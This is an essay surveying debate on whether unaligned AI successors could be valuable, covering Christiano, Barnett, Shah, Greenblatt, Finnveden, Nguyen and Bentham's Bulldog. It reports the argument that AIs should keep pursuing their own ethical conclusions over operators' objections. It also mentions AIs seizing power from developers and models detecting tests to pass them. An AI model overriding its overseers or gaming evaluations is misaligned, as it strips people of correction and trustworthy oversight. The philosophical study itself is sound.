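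The commenter also doubted that we could predict the behavior of aliens whose evolution and social life we barely understand. Doing so might be about as hard as alignment, since anyone who could make such predictions could perhaps use them to align AIs produced by simulated evolution. Christiano asked whether the commenter thought the hardest part was understanding the aliens at all, judging whether their plan counted, or catching them if they realized they were in a simulation and hid that they knew. He thought creating an alien civilization would be incredibly difficult, but the later steps did not seem so hard.

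The commenter then argued that a perfect simulation of a civilization uses less computing power than its host has, and that any simulation running inside it uses less still. If testing requires a perfect simulation of everything the aliens do, including their own tests, then each civilization can only pass control to a smaller one, and two civilizations with equal computing power could not exchange worlds. To avoid this, the simulators would have to predict the aliens' decision without fully simulating it.

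Christiano agreed that this takes some reasoning, but argued that anyone able to rerun evolution could also run many smaller experiments. They could vary the aliens' circumstances, watch how individuals and groups respond, and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions. They could also fake the result of the aliens' own simulation project. Simulating a person who believes they have seen the result of an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating a brain, and far less than running the computation itself. For humans, he imagined predicting what the modern world would do without simulating a population above 100,000.

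These experiments are a good answer to the worry about computing power but a weaker one to the worry about deception, because aliens who suspect they are being tested can behave well in every experiment.

The same commenter proposed modeling the arrangement as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state, and compared it to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Each civilization is a point in a network, with a probability of passing control to each of the others and a probability of stopping in some final state, such as extinction or an aligned AI. The aim is to choose the probabilities so that control usually ends in a good final state. One possible strategy is to form a clique of civilizations that pass control mostly to each other and are easy to recognize without detailed simulation. Enough of them must also have some chance of solving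 alignment. The commenter doubted that this was the best strategy.

Passing control around is not enough to improve the odds of a good outcome. Suppose that each member of the clique has an 18% chance of building an aligned AI, a 2% chance of going extinct and an 80% chance of passing control to another member. The process eventually ends well with a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%, the same as if each member had acted alone. The exchange helps only if the recipients have better odds than the givers, so it depends on Christiano's claim that simulated civilizations face an easier alignment problem.

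### Values, policies and two kinds of good successor

Another commenter asked whether the golden rule means that we care about aliens for their own sake or that helping them is the best policy whatever we care about. Someone who adds concern for aliens to their values and also follows UDT may count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Suppose the golden rule persuades you to give an alien's interests half the weight of your own. If the intuition really came from the benefits of mutual help, UDT already includes those benefits, and the extra weight is a mistake.

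Christiano replied that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any detailed view of values or decision theory, and before the unclear distinction between them. If he learned that decision theory explained the intuition, he would treat it as weaker evidence about values, and if he learned that values explained it, he would treat it as weaker evidence about decision theory. He might still endorse some forms of double counting. Another reader wondered whether we also double count when we care about animals, or when we care more about our friends and family.

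The same commenter divided good successors into two kinds. A *directly* good successor uses our part of the universe in ways that are good by our own values. An *indirectly* good successor may do nothing we value here, but our decision to hand over to it is correlated with aligned AI gaining control somewhere else. Direct value can be added to the calculation for the selfish causal agent. If the alien successor's world is worth v to us instead of nothing, cooperating is the better choice when p exceeds (0.9 − v)/(1.9 − v). At v = 0.5 the threshold falls to about 29%, and at 0.9 or more we don't need the simulation argument. An indirectly good successor can pass Christiano's original test only if its value includes what happens in those other places.

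Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors, but he thought the distinction was muddled because it depends on how far behind the veil of ignorance you step. If you step back far enough to forget your own values, you can describe the same kindness either as a broader set of values or as a bargain between agents with different values.

### AIs that evolution did not produce

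A real simulation would never match conditions on Earth exactly. Christiano asked whether it would matter if the simulated planets were 10% smaller or larger, if the simulators chose some of the randomness to make life more likely, or if a smaller population evolved over more generations. He had a weak intuition that none of these differences would matter much morally.

The decision-theoretic argument seemed to Christiano more sensitive to such details than the golden rule. To judge whether a civilization would give up its world, the simulators have to see how it behaves when it believes its situation is real. They could evolve life by some shortcut and then place it in a world with a plausible sky and fossil record. If these are convincing enough, the inhabitants still can't be sure whether they are in a simulation, and neither can we, since our own history and sky might be fabricated too.

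AI systems that developers train on human data to do useful work are much further from our distribution. They did not evolve on a planet, and they may never be in a position to give up a world of their own. The veil of ignorance therefore gives less reason to treat their values as interchangeable with ours, and the argument from correlated choices is weaker if they don't reason about such choices as we do. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a later work called *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* Christiano told 80,000 Hours that how valuable an AI is when its values come from a distribution merely similar to ours was a pretty important question, and that the simulations probably did not matter.

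In the essay, Christiano called the scheme "completely insane" and a hideously intractable way to make an AI. In the interview, he said nobody will run it because nobody can sample from exactly the same distribution as evolution. He offered it only as an existence argument against dismissing every unaligned AI. If people accept that one such AI would be as good as an aligned one, they have to ask which others would be.

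## How much value an unaligned AI would have by default

Christiano's one example of a good successor is weak evidence about the AIs that companies will produce. A LessWrong commenter expected a randomly generated AI to be a bad successor, because human values are complex and fragile and belong to a small region of the space of possible minds. The commenter thought only a process that roughly copies human values could produce a good one, and named two such processes, rerunning evolution and an attempt at alignment that almost works.

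People who think value is fragile compare values to a phone number, where dialing nine of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend. They worry that two sets of values could give the same judgments in every situation anyone has met so far, yet lead to entirely different outcomes when a superintelligence searches all possible arrangements of matter for the best one. But two humans' values could also diverge this way. If small differences ruin the future, an aligned AI that serves somebody else may be little better for you than an unaligned one. Fragility is a reason to favor alignment only if human values, after reflection, are much closer to one another than to the AI's.

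Developers also train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing rather than picking them at random, and this training might itself roughly copy human values.

### Barnett's case that alignment is neutral

Matthew Barnett relies on this possibility in his 2024 essay, which is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs than Christiano's. He asks whether alignment matters to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, no matter whose it is. Giving an AI our preferences instead of its own does not in itself add welfare. Doing so helps only if aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or to want to create conscious beings.

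Barnett doubted both. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm, and many people think both species are conscious, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness in terms of information processing that a machine could also do. An AI might also enjoy making paperclips, and Barnett did not see why a person's desire for a luxury watch is worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

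One commenter explained why such evidence does not persuade many pessimists. These pessimists see intelligence as the ability to optimize for goals, and consciousness, joy and curiosity as separate features of the human mind. On this view, an artificial optimizer could lack all three, however often evolution has produced them. The commenter suspected that this view of intelligence is wrong.

Few humans are total utilitarians, and Barnett thought that people mostly create extra conscious beings to use them, as they do with animals raised for meat. Most people also want to leave wild land alone, while an unaligned AI might cover it with data centers that run vast numbers of conscious minds. Since unaligned AIs will learn moral concepts from human data, Barnett thought they might be as utilitarian as humans, or more so. He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment is very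 uncertain and plausibly about neutral.

He reached different verdicts for people who care about other things.

| What matters | Aligning AI | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, whoever has it | Unclear, plausibly neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the delay is for alignment |
| The survival of the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any non-negligible risk |
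| People alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

Barnett finds the second view speciesist. It would justify delaying a cure for aging by 100 years, and letting billions of people die, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. The one-in-three figure in the last row comes from models by the economist Chad Jones. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the wealth from AI can justify a gamble that large. If welfare has a ceiling, even infinite wealth adds little, and people should accept only small risks. They can accept larger ones if AI also extends lives, because they are then risking years of life to gain years of life.

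Only the first row is relevant to Christiano's test, which sets aside what happens to people on Earth. If unaligned AIs produced about as much value as aligned ones, they would be worth close to 1 on his scale, far above his guess of 25%, and many would pass his test. In another discussion, a critic referred Barnett to Christiano's essay. Barnett replied that he took Christiano to be arguing in the same direction as him, that unaligned AIs might be valuable even if we would prefer aligned ones. Christiano argued that some unaligned AIs might be valuable, but not that the ones we would get by default would be nearly as good as aligned ones.

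### Value that somebody creates on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed with Barnett's essay about where the value would come from. Barnett had compared what humans and AIs would consume and which minds would do the work, but Greenblatt expected nearly all the value to come from someone deliberately using computing power to create good lives. A computer can hold far more value if the minds on it are designed for that purpose than if they are there to do a job. Christiano had expected little value from by-products for the same reason.

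On this view, a small group of altruists could matter more than everyone else. Suppose people with 10% of the wealth want to use vast amounts of computation to do good, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers may spend their money on land on Earth or the most attractive stars, which need little computing power, so the altruists could buy most of the computation cheaply. This weakens Barnett's point that most humans are not utilitarians.

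Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons. Greenblatt answered that selfish people have little reason to create others, and that about ten billion humans enjoying themselves is a very inefficient way to produce welfare. Barnett thought this might count against alignment, since a small, rich human population could be worse than a vast number of AIs that each consume less. Greenblatt considered the welfare in both cases negligible compared with what a deliberate effort to produce it could achieve.

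It was still unsettled whether humans or unaligned AIs would make more of that effort. Greenblatt cared about what he would value after long reflection. He expected thoughtful humans to converge on something similar, but thought current training might give AIs messy and specific values that leave out what he cared about. Barnett doubted that reflection leads different people to the same values, and asked why, if it does, we should trust other humans to do the reflecting but not AIs.

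Greenblatt guessed that leaving the future to other humans would reduce its value to him by a factor of 5 to 20, and leaving it to unaligned AIs by a factor of 20 to 100. The low ends of these ranges make an unaligned future worth a quarter as much as a human one, and the high ends make it worth a fifth. That is close to Christiano's 25%, though both numbers are guesses. Greenblatt added that if he shared Barnett's view of how humans would use their resources, he would campaign for humanity to give most of them to a carefully designed AI successor with broadly reasonable moral views.

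In a similar discussion that did not refer to Christiano, Neyman asked in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* whether the world a misaligned AI creates "rounds to zero" or still has substantial positive value. One respondent rated it considerably better than a universe whose resources nobody ever uses, but probably somewhat worse than one with no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might use the space instead. In terms of Christiano's test, this puts the AI above 0 but below e, the value of extinction when there may be aliens. The respondent attributed perhaps half of the AI's value to acausal trade and half to the AI itself.

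### A lottery over values

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found it strange to expect AIs with unknown values to serve utilitarianism better than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians. He illustrated this with a toy model in which a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's high-level moral concepts, and one of them is yours. Humans hold 1,000 of these sets, including yours, and an aligned AI weights those 1,000 equally, so your values get a weight of 1/1,000.

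An unaligned AI holds S of the million, drawn at random. The chance that yours are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. The expected weight is

(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000,

whatever S is. By this measure the aligned AI is a thousand times better for you.

Barnett objected that the model makes utilitarian values too narrow and fragile. Changing the numbers shows how much this matters. If 10,000 of the million sets, or 1%, are close enough to yours to satisfy you, the AI's random draw gives them an expected weight of 1%. The 1,000 human sets include yours and, if the other 999 are also random, about ten more that satisfy you, for a weight of about 1.1%, so the aligned AI is only about 10% better. Shah himself did not think broadly utilitarian values were fragile. He meant the model only to show why someone who has values should not want to redraw them,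 other things being equal.

Barnett then asked whether Shah worried as much about ordinary generational replacement, since we don't know the values of future humans either, and utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah agreed that it would be bad if future generations saw glory only in war and enslaved their enemies. But he expected future humans' values to be closer to his than an unaligned AI's would be, because he shares much more background with them. His argument doesn't require values to be innate, because some values may help many human cultures thrive but be of no use to a society of AIs.

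Barnett gave three other examples of changes that would make our successors less like us: genetic engineering, uploading humans onto computers, and the arrival of a conscious alien species with human-level intelligence. He did not think any of them was clearly bad for an impartial utilitarian. Shah considered the first two broadly fine. The aliens worried him more, though less than unaligned AI in general, because they would not be superintelligent.

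Barnett and Shah still disagreed about why some humans are utilitarians. Barnett thought creating many good experiences was a simple goal that many kinds of minds might come up with. Shah thought the explanation had to include pleasure, pain and empathy, which AIs may lack. Evolution had to put learning and thinking in the same brain, and pain may be part of how it did so. In current AI training, a separate procedure measures the model's errors and adjusts the model, which never receives the measurement as an input it could feel. Shah gave something like this explanation a 20% chance of being right, but called the number made up.

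Barnett added that AIs might lack the intuitions that hold humans back from utilitarianism. Shah answered that they might equally lack the intuitions that draw humans towards it, in which case lacking the first kind would not make them more utilitarian.

Barnett and Shah turned out to be imagining different AIs. Barnett used "unaligned AI" to mean one that doesn't share the preferences of its creator or user, just as an employee doesn't share all of an employer's. He assumed that developers would still train it to be docile and humanlike, because otherwise nobody would buy it. Shah said that he might agree with Barnett about such an AI, but would call it the result of fairly successful alignment. Shah also accepted that alignment work is plausibly neutral or even negative for a total utilitarian, and objected mainly to Barnett using this uncertainty to argue against slowing AI down.

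Barnett's default AI is therefore a mild case of unaligned AI as Christiano defines it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett favors giving such AIs legal standing and some control of the future, as people do with children who don't share their exact values. An estimate of these AIs' value is little help in estimating the value of an AI that had seized power from its developers, the kind Greenblatt had in mind.

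### Does waiting favor human values?

Another commenter thought total utilitarians should support alignment even if Barnett was right, because people could still hand over control to AI later. Christiano had also made this argument from option value.

Barnett replied that this view of option value arbitrarily favors the human species. He argued that delaying AI is also a choice about whose values come next, because the present generation will be replaced either way. It can die of old age and leave the world to its descendants, or it can develop AI, which might replace it but might also let it live much longer.

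Greenblatt took a middle position, arguing that human control preserves your options only if you expect the people who end up controlling the resources to share your outlook and choose reasonably. Another commenter suggested that the options worth protecting need not be human ones, since a weak unaligned AI that takes over too early might cause extinction or lock in bad values, and so prevent better AIs from appearing.

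This last version avoids the charge of favoritism and gives even someone who would welcome AI successors a reason for caution. But Barnett's objection still reduces the option's value, because a utilitarian gains nothing from a choice that humans will never make.

### Better dispositions for AIs that nobody controls

Christiano's plan B, in case alignment fails, was to learn which unaligned AIs are good successors. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, took up his argument directly. Its human author wrote it in a back-and-forth with several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Lukas Finnveden turned plan B into a research program in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), which cites Christiano's essay and thanks him for discussing the experimental part.

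Finnveden asks which unaligned AIs we should prefer in a future where they take power or could take it. Some would deal better with other powerful agents, such as aliens, rival AIs, or humans who can still fight back. It might help if an AI had no spite, the wish to frustrate others as an end in itself. It might also help if each additional galaxy mattered less to it than the last, since it would then have less reason to risk a war over everything. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence about those of distant agents may cooperate with them in the way Oesterheld describes.

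Finnveden also adapts Christiano's exchange of worlds. Researchers would put simulated AI systems through the same test instead of evolving a civilization, and might then have reason to empower the systems that pass. This would extend the argument to AIs that evolution did not produce, where Christiano's version was weakest. Finnveden calls the idea incredibly complicated and asks only for further analysis of whether it has merit.

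A more modest aim is an AI that cares about humans enough to leave them a small utopia. The AI would give up almost nothing by doing this, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of the reachable universe. For the same reason, the utopia would add almost nothing to the AI's value under Christiano's test, which concerns what the AI does with the rest of the universe.

In practice, researchers need to find out which traits training can influence. They could train language models on different data or with different methods, then measure traits that nobody had trained for. For instance, they could compare models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also played cooperative games, and see which become spiteful. They could present dilemmas in which niceness, cooperation and honor call for different actions, to learn which of these traits go together. They would also have to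 test the models in situations very unlike the training data, because the results matter only if they hold when humans have lost control.

Finnveden acknowledges the program's main weakness, which is that training a model to behave well in the cases we can test may produce a fix that works only in those cases. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and release the one that scores best, but the models might detect the test's purpose and change their behavior to pass it. He thinks lack of spite may be easier to obtain than the full set of human values, which is too complex to arise without a targeted search. He also stresses that all these schemes would be significantly worse than successful alignment.

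Chi Nguyen's 2024 list of things to work on besides human control builds on Finnveden's series. One item is fussiness, or how hard an AI's preferences are to satisfy. An AI content with many outcomes should be easier for other civilizations to live with. Researchers could measure how models behave towards risk, which is related to fussiness, and check whether prompts or training can change that behavior in unfamiliar situations. GPT-4 once suggested that a revived Hitler should spend 6.3 billion years in solitary confinement, and Nguyen also proposed testing whether a model that sees examples of just punishment goes on to recommend extreme cruelty.

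Another item complicates the LessWrong commenter's hope for attempts at alignment that almost work, because it suggests that a rough copy of human values isn't always better than no copy. An obedient AI with an excellent understanding of human values could do far more harm than an AI that makes paperclips if someone typed "approve" instead of "disapprove" and so told it never to do anything that humanity would approve of. Nguyen was unsure how realistic such a disaster is with current methods, but suggested that companies could have a language model check long instructions for reversed meanings.

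Some of Nguyen's other proposals are for futures in which humans stay in control. These include training AIs on difficult, high-stakes philosophical questions and teaching them to defer to humans where evidence is limited and much depends on intuition. Nguyen's best guess, which had often changed, was that influencing uncontrolled AIs matters less than keeping control but deserves more work than it gets.

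### Handing over on purpose

The argument for AI successors has since shifted from accidental handovers to deliberate ones. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes up Christiano's question but doesn't build on his essay. The pseudonymous writer, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks giving the world to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and also worries about amoral AIs that maximize profit. But Bentham's Bulldog argues that humans should eventually give most important decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and change their values in response.

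Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. In the best one, someone uses the universe according to the right values. In the second, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views, which the author guesses is worth less than 10% of the first. In the third, nobody follows any moral view, much as today, and this is worth less than 10% of the second. The author expects the third future if humans stay in charge, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or demanding.

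If the aligned future, worth 1 on Christiano's scale, is the unguided one, then by these guesses it has less than 1% of the value of the best future. An AI with a 5% chance of bringing about the best future, and otherwise worth nothing, would then have more than five times the expected value of the aligned future and would easily pass his test. Barnett also had a low opinion of what humans would do with the universe, but he used it to argue that default AIs might be no worse, while Bentham's Bulldog uses it to argue for building better ones.

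Such an AI would not fit neatly into Christiano's categories of aligned and unaligned. It is aligned as long as its operators want it to pursue whatever is good. If they later object to its conclusions about what is good and it carries on anyway, it becomes an unaligned AI that may be a good successor. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this outcome, arguing that if AIs judge better than humans, a human veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

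The essay still proposes ways to keep some option value. Before any handover, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and the AIs should have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. An early handover should ideally include a legal way for humans to take power back. People might also keep the solar system and leave only the distant stars to the AIs.

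The comparison with chess assumes that somebody can tell who is better. Carlsen's wins show that he is better at chess, but no similar result shows who is right about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have surpassed the best humans at philosophy, and designing benchmarks to test this. But part of the essay's case against human control is that philosophers who have spent their lives on these questions still disagree.
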